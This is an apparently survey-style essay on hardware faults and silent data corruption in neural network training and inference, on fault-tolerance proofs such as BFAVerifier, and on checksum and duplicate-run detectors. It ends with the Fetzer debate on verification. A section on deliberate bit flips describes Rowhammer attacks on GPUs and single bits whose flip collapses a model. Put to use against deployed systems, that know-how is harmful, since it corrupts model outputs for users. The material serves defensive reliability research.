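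In these experiments, one faulty machine did all the computing, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large training run. Frequent checking may have suppressed some faults, however. One machine produced a single burst of errors in 4,000 steps when the researchers checked every block, but produced errors in every step when they checked once per step. Frequent checks leave the chip idle more often, and some faults seem to occur only when the chip is busy.

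Three of the four researchers later varied the training settings on 12 faulty machines. With a low learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, each machine's final loss was at most 0.17% above the result on healthy hardware. At ten times that rate, five machines did clearly worse and training broke down on one. The higher rate gave the best result on healthy hardware, so a team that tunes its settings for performance may also make its training more vulnerable to faulty hardware. Most of the danger came early in training, since the same high rate raised the final loss by at most 0.05% when the machines started from a healthy model 2,000 steps into training.

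A larger model could also expose a fault that a smaller one did not. One machine made no errors with the standard model but produced NaN values when it trained a model with wider layers. Skipping the affected steps did not help, and training broke down after about 1,500 steps.

### Injected errors in training

Simulated faults let researchers choose where and when an error occurs. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions while it trained language models in bfloat16. In their first experiment, on a model with 60 million parameters, only flips in the exponent, not the sign or significand, had a measurable effect on the final loss.

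The effect also depended on whether the error occurred in a training step's forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, or its backward pass, which computes the gradients. Errors in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss or extreme attention scores, but rarely a lasting change. Errors in the backward pass were much more harmful because they went directly into the weight updates. The gradient's overall size was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to 10^19 or infinity.

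Training programs normally guard against large gradients by clipping, which scales the entire gradient down if its overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (1000, 0.4) becomes roughly (1, 0.0004). If the 1000 was an error, clipping reduces it but also makes the correct value, 0.4, about 1000 times smaller.

With gradient clipping, an infinite gradient makes the scaling factor 1/∞, or zero, so the program discards that step's gradients and updates the weights using only earlier ones. In a large run, where thousands of GPUs combine their gradients, one GPU's infinity could waste the work of all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so they did not test this. Without clipping, the result was worse because the program divides each update by a running average based on past gradients. When that average became infinite, the updates fell to zero and training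 stopped making progress.

A longer test of 10,000 steps used faults with a strong effect. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Model size | Final loss without faults | Final loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The faults set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 training steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault, even though these differences look small. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, with errors in about 3% of the steps, some 200 times the share that Google confirmed while training Gemini 2.5. In a shorter test with the smallest model, one fault per thousand steps made no measurable difference.

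Xia and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the forward pass. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in one layer of two small language models, in 1% of the training steps, and recorded the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to compute its relevance scores, caused small jumps in the loss but the largest lasting damage, while errors in the parts of the network that carry content from token to token caused large jumps that mostly faded.

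The likely explanation is that attention hides these errors. However wrong a relevance score is, the resulting weights still lie between 0 and 1, so no huge number appears later in the network, but the model attends to the wrong words and learns from the result.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Altenbernd and colleagues compared the final loss with a baseline that varied by 0.006 between runs. Xia and colleagues' identical runs varied by less than 0.0005, so they could detect lasting damage about 13 times smaller. Altenbernd and colleagues also saw extreme relevance scores when they injected errors into the calculation of those scores, but no clear increase in the final loss. Xia and colleagues also corrupted far more values at once, which makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare.

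The studies also differ on the backward pass. Xia and colleagues found it vulnerable almost everywhere, which they attribute to gradients being small. Small numbers have more zeros in the upper part of their exponent, and flipping a zero there makes the number larger. Altenbernd and colleagues saw a clear rise in the final loss only for certain calculations and bits.

Xia and colleagues also tested two larger models with errors in nearly every training step. Training broke down when each error corrupted 100,000 values. When each error corrupted 10 values, the final loss rose by only about 0.02, but each model's top choice for the next token differed from that of its fault-free version in 6% to 7% of cases.

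Injected faults can produce far larger gradient errors than the 5.1% maximum that Ma and colleagues saw on real machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the real faults were mostly outside the matrix-multiply circuits. They also chose to flip exponent bits, while a real defect may favour bits that matter less. To narrow this gap, *LLM-PRISM* bases its injected errors on a detailed simulation of permanent faults in a GPU's circuits. Its 7,664 training runs, in two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format, generally withstood infrequent faults, but with some circuits and number formats, training broke down even at moderate fault rates.

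### Errors while a model is in use

In 2017, Guanpeng Li and others published an early study of silent errors in chips designed for neural networks. As Altenbernd and colleagues summarise it, the effect of an error varied with the network's architecture, its number format and the position of the wrong bit. Much of the later research dealt with image classifiers. In a language model, a single wrong token can also change the rest of the answer.

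Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the instructions of a GPU running six language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. One fault crashed the program or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, eight faults would do so in 85.9% of runs, so the faults seem to act almost independently.

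Most of the failures were crashes, which an operator can at least notice. In a separate test with 3,000 single-fault runs on each model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors, or about 1% of the runs. In 89% of them, the fault produced a wrong number. In one case, a flipped exponent bit turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. In the other 11%, the fault corrupted a memory address, so the GPU read from or wrote to the wrong place. A guarantee that allows only for wrong weights or wrong sums would not cover these address errors.

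Flipping the top exponent bit again had the most effect, silently changing the output in about 24% of runs for two of the three model families. Flips in the lower bits did so in less than 1%. The effect also depended on where the error appeared. An error that reached the output of a normalisation step changed the model's answer less than 2% of the time in most cases. In one model, an error that reached the output of the final layer changed the answer more than 18% of the time. That layer scores the possible next tokens, and no later layer can correct its errors.

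In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one bit flip per question into three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on 13 sets of test questions. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on maths and programming.

Several things made the damage worse:

- **Timing.** An error was most harmful while the model was producing its first token, which in a multiple-choice test is often the whole answer. In longer answers, early errors did more harm than late ones. In one maths problem, most moments were safe, but errors at two particular steps cut accuracy by up to 10%.
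- **Depth.** Accuracy dropped most when the error occurred in the last three or four blocks of the network. Earlier errors had more layers to pass through, which often corrected them.
- **Persistence.** A wrong weight in memory affects every later token, while a single wrong calculation may affect only one. On programming problems, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 40.18% after a wrong calculation during the reading of the prompt, and to 38.23% after a wrong weight.
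- **Number format.** Models recovered best with 8-bit integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

A longer prompt helped one model answer science questions correctly despite the errors. Its accuracy was 78.46% with no worked examples in the prompt and 81.76% with ten. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after an error. Claude similarly inserted stray Thai and Chinese characters during Anthropic's compiler trouble in 2025, so a software bug and a hardware fault can produce the same symptom.

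Larger models are not reliably more robust to wrong values. Chai and colleagues found that within each family, the larger model crashed or changed its output less often, but on particular tasks it was sometimes more robust and sometimes less. Altenbernd and colleagues cite another study in which extra size did not improve resilience.

These percentages describe what happens after a fault, so they don't measure how often users get wrong answers. Single bit flips are also a better model of particle strikes than of the defective chips that data-centre operators find. A defective chip tends to fail repeatedly and often gets several bits wrong at once, so a user whose requests keep going to it may face many errors per answer.

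### Does a changed answer mean a wrong answer?

A language model can often give the same correct answer in different words, so counting changed outputs overstates the harm. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured by how much for a part of memory that many users share. When all requests to a service begin with the same instructions, the server can process those instructions once, store the results and reuse them. A wrong bit in the stored results affects every request that uses them.

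They flipped one bit at a time at 30 random places in this memory, in a model with 8 billion parameters, and checked only questions that the model had answered correctly before. These results are for one of the two main kinds of flip they tested, and the other gave almost the same figures.

| Task | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers that were wrong | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
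| Programming problems | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

Changing a trivia answer usually makes it wrong because the answer is only a few words long, but a correct program can be written in many ways.

Nearly all the harm was on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these by asking the model each question 16 times with some randomness and no fault. These questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for every trivia answer that a flip made wrong.

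For some tasks, the flip changed answers about as often as ordinary server conditions do. Processing the programming problems in a different batch, with no fault, changed 11% of the answers and made none of them wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning, a different batch made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. An operator who saw such mistakes would have little reason to suspect the hardware.

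### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker who looks for the worst case could do far more damage than random faults do on average. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which about three in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. In the worst trial, the model's perplexity reached 6,442, meaning it was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 6,442 tokens. Further tests found single bits that could each cause a similar collapse if flipped.

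This model was vulnerable even though it stored its weights as 8-bit integers, and integers were the most resilient format in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A format that is resilient on average can still leave a few weights that the whole model depends on.

Attackers can flip bits even in a memory chip that isn't defective, by using one part of it so intensively that some neighbouring cells change. This effect is called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs, using cards with GDDR6 memory, and reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. This was a research demonstration, and the researchers reported it to Nvidia and to cloud providers.

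Error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in a stored word and detects two, but Yamamoto and Matsuura note that three can escape detection. They also note that some cloud providers leave error correction off by default because it reduces usable memory and speed. In their scenario, an attacker shares a GPU with the victim. They simulated the flips in software, assumed that the attacker could choose the bit's position within a number, and did not show that such an attack works on a real service.

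A certificate does not protect against this, because it describes the weights that the verifier read. If an attacker later changes those weights in memory, the running network no longer matches the certificate, even though the file on disk still does.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to a proved property

None of these experiments began with a certified network. They measured loss, accuracy or changes in the output, which may not show whether a proved property still holds.

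A fault can greatly reduce a network's accuracy without violating a property proven about it. If a fault makes a digit classifier answer "3" to every image, its accuracy falls to about 10%, but it is perfectly robust because no change to an image can change the answer. Similarly, an ACAS Xu network that always advises a strong left turn would be dangerous to fly with, but it would satisfy Property 3, which only forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead.

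A fault can also break a guarantee without affecting accuracy. If a network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 classifies an image with a margin of 3, the certified radius is 0.3. If a persistent fault lowers the margin to 1, the image keeps its class, but the margin now supports a radius of only 0.1, even if the Lipschitz constant has not changed. An accuracy test would not reveal this because it checks only the original image, not nearby ones.

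Of these studies, a test by Yamamoto and Matsuura came closest to checking a rule. The model had instructions to refuse requests for medical advice. They tested 30 flips of one kind with each of 89 requests, and the model broke the rule in 12 of 2,670 answers. Each time, it refused as instructed but then made a medical claim, such as blaming a stiff neck on the user's pillow. Eleven of the 30 flips caused at least one such answer, but all 12 answers came from the same two requests, so a test without those two would have found no violations.

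## Can a guarantee cover hardware faults?

A guarantee can cover hardware faults if the possible faults are known in advance, but so far this has worked only for small networks and for faults in one weight at a time. Run-time checks cover more kinds of fault, often with little overhead, and operators use similar checks to find and remove defective chips. All of these checks miss some faults, so combining them with a proof gives only a probability that the property holds.

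### Proving a property for every possible bit flip

A fault model states which hardware errors can occur and how many. One example is "up to n bits flip in any one weight or bias". The verifier then has to prove

for all x, and for every network f′ that these faults can produce: if P(x) then Q(f′(x))

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, did this with a tool called BFAVerifier. They illustrate the problem using a network with 4-bit weights. The computer stores the integer −1 as 1111, and flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. With a step size of 1/7, the weight changes from about −0.14 to 1, −0.71, −0.43 or −0.29. For the input (1, 1), the network's two scores are 0 and −0.14, so the first class wins. If the weight's sign bit flips, the second score becomes 1 and the second class wins.

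To verify a network against bit flips in a parameter, BFAVerifier replaces the parameter with an interval that contains all its possible faulty values, then bounds the network's outputs for the whole interval at once. This avoids having to build and verify every faulty network separately. An 8-bit network with 50,000 parameters has 400,000 versions with one flipped bit, and 8.1 million if up to four bits of the same parameter can flip. Intervals that include both positive and negative values give loose bounds, so BFAVerifier splits them at zero, and it keeps halving any interval for which the proof fails. An integer-programming solver checks the parameters that remain. The interval stage was up to 30 times faster than checking the faulty networks one by one.

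For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance task, the researchers chose 55 pairs of a retrained 8-bit network and a property that it satisfied without faults. They then allowed one, two or four flipped bits in any single parameter, which gave 165 cases. BFAVerifier proved that the property still held in 14 cases, showed that it could fail in 133, and ran out of time on 18. For each property, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average, but a single unsafe parameter is enough to break a guarantee.

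The digit classifiers did better. In 51 of 120 tests on six small 8-bit networks, no single bit flip could change the class of an unaltered image. For two networks with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, BFAVerifier proved robustness in 612 of 720 cases, disproved it in 20 and left 88 undecided. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because among the small networks, one with five hidden layers of 30 neurons passed on all 20 images and one with five layers of 50 failed on all 20. On networks with up to six million parameters, the researchers tested only a random sample of the parameters, which doesn't give a guarantee for the whole network.

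When a property is refuted, BFAVerifier lists the parameters it could not prove safe, so an engineer can protect those few parameters instead of the whole network.

### What the fault model leaves out

BFAVerifier assumes that only one parameter is wrong. A network with 130,000 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs of them, and Zhang and colleagues leave handling so many combinations to future work. Their fault model also assumes that the chip reads the faulty weight and then computes correctly. It therefore covers a particle strike or a simple Rowhammer attack on stored weights, but not a defective multiplier or a corrupted memory address.

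The tests cover only networks with quantised weights. In a 32-bit floating-point network, flipping an exponent bit can make a weight extremely large. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect attacks on these networks to succeed almost always, and they recommend searching for such attacks instead of trying to prove that none exist. BFAVerifier's interval stage accounts for floating-point rounding, but its second stage relies on the Gurobi solver, which also has rounding errors.

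*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a convolutional layer in an image network stores a weight once and uses it at many positions, so one fault in memory affects all of them. This makes BFAVerifier's bounds looser but does not increase the number of cases it has to check.

Defences can also depend on convenient fault models. *SANAI* (2026) protects a network's most important weights with an error-correcting code and hides the check bits in other weights. Its main fault model assumes that bits flip independently and that the weights carrying the check bits stay intact, so it doesn't cover faults in those weights.

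### Checking a matrix product with a sum

Instead of listing the possible faults, a program can check the results as it runs. Checksums do this cheaply for matrix products, which make up most of a network's work. Take the matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |

and the input (1, 1). The outputs are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7. The column sums of the matrix are (4, 6), and multiplying them by the same input gives 4 + 6 = 10. The two outputs must therefore add up to 10. If a fault turns the 7 into a 9, they add up to 12 and the check fails.

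A second checksum can locate the error and correct it. It counts the first row once and the second row twice, which gives column sums of (7, 10) and an expected total of 17. The faulty outputs give 3 + 2 × 9 = 21, which is 4 too high. The plain total was 2 too high, and 4 / 2 = 2, so the error is in the second output. Subtracting 2 from that output restores the 7. This works if only one output is wrong. If faults change both outputs, from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6, the plain total is still 10 and the plain check passes.

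For large matrices, the check takes far less work than the product, but rounding can make a healthy chip fail it. Suppose the exact outputs were 3.4 and 7.4 and the chip rounded every result to a whole number. The outputs would become 3 and 7, which add up to 10, while the checksum of 10.8 would round to 11. The check would therefore have to allow a difference of 1. A fault that turned the 7 into an 8 would then pass, and in this case the totals would match exactly.

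### How large the tolerance has to be

A worst-case rounding bound gives a safe but very loose tolerance. According to *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026), such bounds are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual rounding errors, so checks that use them miss most detectable faults. The paper's method estimates the likely rounding error from the average and spread of the numbers in the matrices. It gives tolerances 7 to 20 times the actual error in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. In the paper's tests, it raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 results. On Huawei's Ascend chips, it slowed matrix products by 12% on average.

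Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the tolerance instead of using the standard formula, which requires the number of terms times the unit roundoff to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms in bfloat16, this product is far above 1. Khosla collected about 80 million checksum differences from a healthy GPU and extrapolated to a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million matrix products. He then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest bits of the significand. He had set a target of 90% for exponent flips before collecting any data, and reports the result as a failure.

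His code also had a bug. A fault can make the checksum difference infinite or invalid, and a simple test of whether it exceeds the tolerance can then return false. The worst errors therefore passed the check until an audit found the bug.

Real defects may be harder to catch than injected ones. Khosla notes that when Ma and colleagues tried a checksum in 32-bit arithmetic on their 15 faulty machines, it missed the corruption on 14 of them. Some of those faults may have been outside the matrix circuits, where a matrix checksum cannot detect them. Altenbernd and colleagues also point out that a similar checksum is difficult or impossible to find for many non-linear operations.

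Gao and colleagues found that, on chips that add up the products in 32 bits, a check before the final rounding to 16 bits can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check after it. Programmers have to build the earlier check into the kernel itself.

### Running the calculation twice

A duplicate run works for every kind of operation, and if the program is deterministic it needs no tolerance, because any difference in the bits is an error. But it roughly doubles the work, and if both runs use the same chip, a defect can give the same wrong answer twice. Meta's faulty core made the same mistake every time, so repeating the calculation on that core would not have revealed the error.

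Training programs already repeat some calculations to save memory, so a detector can compare the original and repeated results with little overhead. AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues used at ByteDance, does this by comparing a short fingerprint of each result. It also computes checksums in 32 bits before the final rounding. If a checksum looks suspicious, the program saves the inputs and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports a fault only if the bits differ.

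For attention layers, AEGIS uses the fact that the weights on earlier tokens add up to 1. The column sums of two gradient matrices must therefore agree, so one comparison checks several steps of the calculation. The whole system slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. To keep the slowdown this small, it checks only a sample of some operations and temporarily raises its tolerance after a suspicious result, so it can miss small or rare errors.

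Xia and colleagues chose which computations to duplicate based on their findings about which errors do lasting damage. Their system computes attention's queries and keys twice, because errors there are hard to notice later, and elsewhere only checks for sudden changes in size. It also multiplies small gradients by a power of two, so that more of their upper exponent bits are 1 and a flip is more likely to shrink them than to make them enormous. In their tests, they assumed that faults were temporary and would not affect both runs in the same way, whereas the fault in Meta's core was persistent and could produce the same error in both.

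The detector by Altenbernd and colleagues checks only for unusual weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This suits training, where small errors often fade. It would be less useful for protecting a certificate, because an error that barely affects the loss can still exceed a small certified margin.

Error-correcting memory is still useful alongside these detectors, because a duplicate run that reads the same wrong weight gives the same wrong result. But error-correcting memory does not catch wrong calculations or errors on unprotected communication paths between components.

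### Accepting results within error bounds

The two runs can't be compared exactly if they use different kinds of GPU, because rounding makes their results differ. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operation. The system is designed for customers who rent computing power from a provider they don't trust, but a wrong result from a faulty chip raises the same problem.

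The model's owner publishes fingerprints of the weights and of the list of operations. The provider runs the model and posts the result. Anyone with comparable hardware can rerun the model and dispute the result within a set period. In a dispute, the two sides divide the calculation into parts, find the first part where they disagree by more than the tolerance, and divide that part again until one operation is left. For a model with 1,000 operations, this takes about ten rounds if each round halves the part in dispute.

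Yao and colleagues use two tolerances for that last operation. One is a worst-case rounding bound, which is quick to check. The other comes from measured differences between four GPU models and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for transformers, but applying it requires a vote by a small committee with an honest majority. They tested both by trying to change a model's answer using only errors small enough to pass. No attempt succeeded against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone.

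Normal runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model took 0.3% longer. This doesn't include the time needed to rerun the model to check its answer, and a wrong answer stands if nobody does this check in time.

TAO's worst-case bounds would fit well with a certificate that allows for rounding, such as Murray's. If every operation's result stays within the error the certificate allows, the property holds for that run, even if the chip is faulty. A checksum can't guarantee this, because it limits only the sum of the errors, and individual errors can cancel. But the tests of TAO used ordinary models without certificates, and somebody would have to check every operation of a run, not only a disputed one.

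The table compares the detectors. The figures come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Source | What the method checks | Reported result | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Matrix products | Caught all flips in the top five exponent bits | 12% |
| Khosla | Matrix products, after rounding | Caught 76% of single exponent flips and no low-bit flips | Not given |
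| Lei and colleagues | Matrix products, attention and repeated calculations | Found 18 real incidents, with one known miss | 0.86% |
| Xia and colleagues | Queries and keys, plus sudden changes elsewhere | Kept training close to normal despite injected faults | 1.65% to 6.76% |
| Yao and colleagues | Any disputed operation | No successful attacks with measured tolerances | 0.3%, plus reruns |

### Finding the defective chip

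When engineers detect an error in a large cluster, any of thousands of GPUs could have caused it. ByteDance's engineers once restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, at different steps, and others ran normally. A software bug would usually have made the loss jump at the same step each time.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes an earlier ByteDance system that replays the same work on different groups of machines. Lei and colleagues explain that the system divides the cluster into groups in two different ways, then looks for the machine that belongs to both failing groups. For example, if 16 machines are arranged in a four-by-four grid, failures in row 2 and column 3 identify one machine. This takes eight group tests instead of 16 individual ones. Replay can still be very slow for rare errors. Zheng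 and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that appears in only 0.01% of cases could take almost three times as much computation as the whole training run.

SDCHUNTER, the system they used to deal with 40 incidents, starts when something suspicious happens in training, and works in three stages:

1. It divides the cluster into two copies of the training job and gives both the same data. The program compares fingerprints of the results at the points where one group of GPUs passes its work to the next. This adds 3% to the running time and a few training steps, and finds the faulty group within hours. Engineers remove that group and training resumes.
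2. It replays the suspicious step on the removed group and on a healthy one, this time comparing the results of every layer. The first difference leads to the faulty operation and the GPU that carried it out.
3. It repeats the same work on that GPU to confirm the fault, which takes less than an hour and does not hold up training.

All of this works only if healthy GPUs give exactly the same answers, so ByteDance first had to fix the random seeds, use deterministic kernels and make the GPUs combine their results in a fixed order. With rounding differences gone, even one different bit points to a hardware fault. These changes had no measurable effect on training speed, whereas deterministic kernels had noticeably slowed Thinking Machines' language-model server.

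SDCHUNTER starts only after a warning sign, so it misses chips whose errors nobody notices. The operator of a verified network could adapt the idea by regularly sending the same inputs to several machines and comparing the outputs bit for bit. This would reveal defects that those inputs trigger.

### From a proof to a probability

A proof can still be useful when the hardware is imperfect. Suppose it shows that a property holds whenever the hardware computes correctly, and that it already accounts for rounding and for the compiled program. Let q be the probability that an undetected fault affects a run. The property can then fail in that run with probability at most q. Over N runs, the chance of at least one failure is at most

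N · q

This holds even if faults come in clusters. The true risk may be lower, because many faults don't break the property.

ByteDance's record gives a rough value for the rate. In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents, and other tests found one that it had missed. Suppose a company runs a verified network on one GPU for a year, or 8,760 hours, with equally good detection and the same fault rate. The expected number of undetected incidents is

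8,760 / 35,000,000 ≈ 0.00025

so the property would hold all year with a probability of about 99.97%. With 1,000 GPUs, the expected number is 0.25, and the chance of at least one undetected incident is about 22%. Without any detection, the company should expect nearly five incidents a year.

One missed incident is very little evidence, however. If incidents occur independently, a true rate almost five times higher would also be consistent with it at the 95% confidence level, and would raise the chance for 1,000 GPUs to about 70%. The count also excludes any misses that nobody discovered. AEGIS's detection rate may not carry over to a deployed classifier either, because AEGIS relies partly on calculations that training repeats anyway and a deployed classifier normally would not.

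*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) defines a network as fault-tolerant if random faults increase its loss by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This allows for faults that do little harm, but it assumes that components fail fairly independently. A network could also keep its loss within this limit and still violate a particular safety rule.

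Faults that depend on the data are a more serious problem, because a failure rate measured on some inputs may not hold for others. Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a matrix product on a faulty GPU and found that errors appeared only within certain ranges. Suppose a defect always gives a wrong result for one particular input in a million. A test on random inputs gives a failure rate of one in a million, but anyone who supplies that input gets a wrong answer every time. Combining the proof with the measured rate therefore gives a guarantee only for inputs that resemble those used to measure the rate, even though the proof itself covered every input.

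Shared defects mainly undermine the use of duplicate runs to catch errors. If two machines independently give a wrong answer once in a million runs, both will be wrong on the same run about once in a trillion. But if they have the same design flaw, both may give the same wrong answer once in a million runs, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. The error rate can also change with a new generation of chips or as existing chips age.

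An attacker can make the measured rate irrelevant by choosing which bit to flip and when. A proof like BFAVerifier's still applies because it covers the worst flip, but only if the attacker changes no more than one parameter.

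## Which levels must a safety guarantee cover?

The levels a guarantee must cover depend on what might go wrong. For accidental errors, a proof about the real-number network and good tests of the running program may be enough. If someone might attack the system, the proof has to cover every level the attacker can exploit. No proof covers the physical chip or the world in which the network acts. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether this makes proofs about computers pointless or just limited.

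### Can anyone prove anything about a machine?

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which makes a physical machine do things. He argued that deduction can establish what an algorithm does, but that what a machine does can be known only through experience, as with any other physical object. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

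Ten researchers replied with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also pointed out that researchers were already applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and chips. Fetzer answered that compilers and chips are physical things too once they run, so in his view no verification of a physical system can be conclusive.

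The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits it. This is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still have good reason to use it.

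Barwise also described two of the more careful replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if you describe a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between a physical gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. Dobson and Randell blamed both camps. They thought supporters of verification had oversold it, and that a proof of correctness rules out only certain kinds of error.

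Ladkin (2019), *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter reply to the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are trivially true. Every program that runs satisfies "the output is 7 or it isn't 7". This refutes the claim, but a broken chip also satisfies that specification, so the proof doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the chip works.

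Barwise seems to have the better argument. But the records of silent data corruption make the reply by Bevier and colleagues look hasty, because whether the gap between a gate and its description is too small to matter depends on how many chips you run.

### The verified chip

Avra Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) made a more practical point than Fetzer's. Cohn had carried out the formal proofs for Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. She explained that Viper did not come with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, although advertisements said it did.

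The designers had described Viper at several levels, from a simple account of what each instruction does down towards the circuit. Cohn proved that the second level agreed with the first. But both levels represented the arithmetic unit by the same symbol, and the proof didn't depend on what that symbol meant, so it would also have held for a chip that couldn't add. The third level described the arithmetic, but its comparison with the top level was never finished. Nobody had tried a formal proof at the gate level, although one of the designers had checked that level by simulation.

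The proofs found mistakes in the specifications that the chips didn't appear to have. The manufacturer had apparently worked from different documents, and production had begun before Cohn's team started. Cohn also made a mistake when she translated a circuit diagram into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the wrong circuit, and noticed only by chance.

A proof also cannot establish anything about behaviour that the specification leaves out. Viper's top-level specification did not include resetting the chip, so no proof based on it could show that the reset worked.

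Cohn therefore wanted anyone using the word "verified" to say at which level and under which assumptions. By that standard, most certificates for neural networks should read "verified for the real-number network described in this exchange file, assuming that the verifier has no bugs". She guessed that abstract correctness of this sort contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems. Fetzer praised the paper, though Cohn had signed one of the letters against him.

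### How far down have proofs gone?

Verification now reaches much further than it did in 1989. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code says it should. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested several compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The few they found in CompCert were outside the proof. One arose because the model of the processor's instructions left out a limit on the size of a number. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong results from the proved parts. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code.

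CompCert keeps floating-point operations in the source code's order, so someone who verified the C code of a small network could compile it without losing the proof. But CompCert produces code for CPUs, not for the GPUs that run large models.

The other famous example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that the C code meets its specification, and they publish their assumptions. These include that the hardware, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches are correct, and that any device able to write directly to memory behaves correctly. Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, wrote in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", leaving attackers and reviewers to look for faults in the rest.

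Few people seem to read the list. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, counted over 8,300 web pages that mention seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project explains on its website why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

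Unstated assumptions are the hardest to check. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory. Most models of a computer rely on the assumption that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. A theorem proved in such a model is still valid, but it doesn't apply to a real machine on which Rowhammer works.

Their other example is Spectre. Suppose a program reads the item at position i of a list only after checking that i is within the list. Many modern processors guess the result of the check and read the item early, and a wrong guess leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can detect. A proof that such traces could never occur would have seemed reasonable until January 2018, when the attack became public. Another such surprise is possible, so we can never know that a list of assumptions is complete.

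According to Paulson, the developers of seL4 still test the parts that the proof assumes, configurations that it doesn't cover, speed, and whether the kernel's functions are the ones that users wanted. He argues that testing can't replace the proof because software is less predictable than a car. A driver who has tried a car on a dry road can guess how it will behave on a hill, but software that works well in tests can fail catastrophically under an oddly specific, seemingly harmless condition. The silent compiler bugs that appear only at certain batch sizes resemble this kind of failure.

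Proofs can also extend below the compiler to the processor's design. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) reports a single theorem about a system that switches a light on or off when it receives a network message. The theorem covers the application, the driver, the compiler and the design of a small processor, so a mismatch between any two of these would have made the proof fail. It assumes that the tools that turned the design into a circuit were correct and that the circuit has no defects. It covers only the signals that the processor sends, so it does not guarantee that the bulb lights up.

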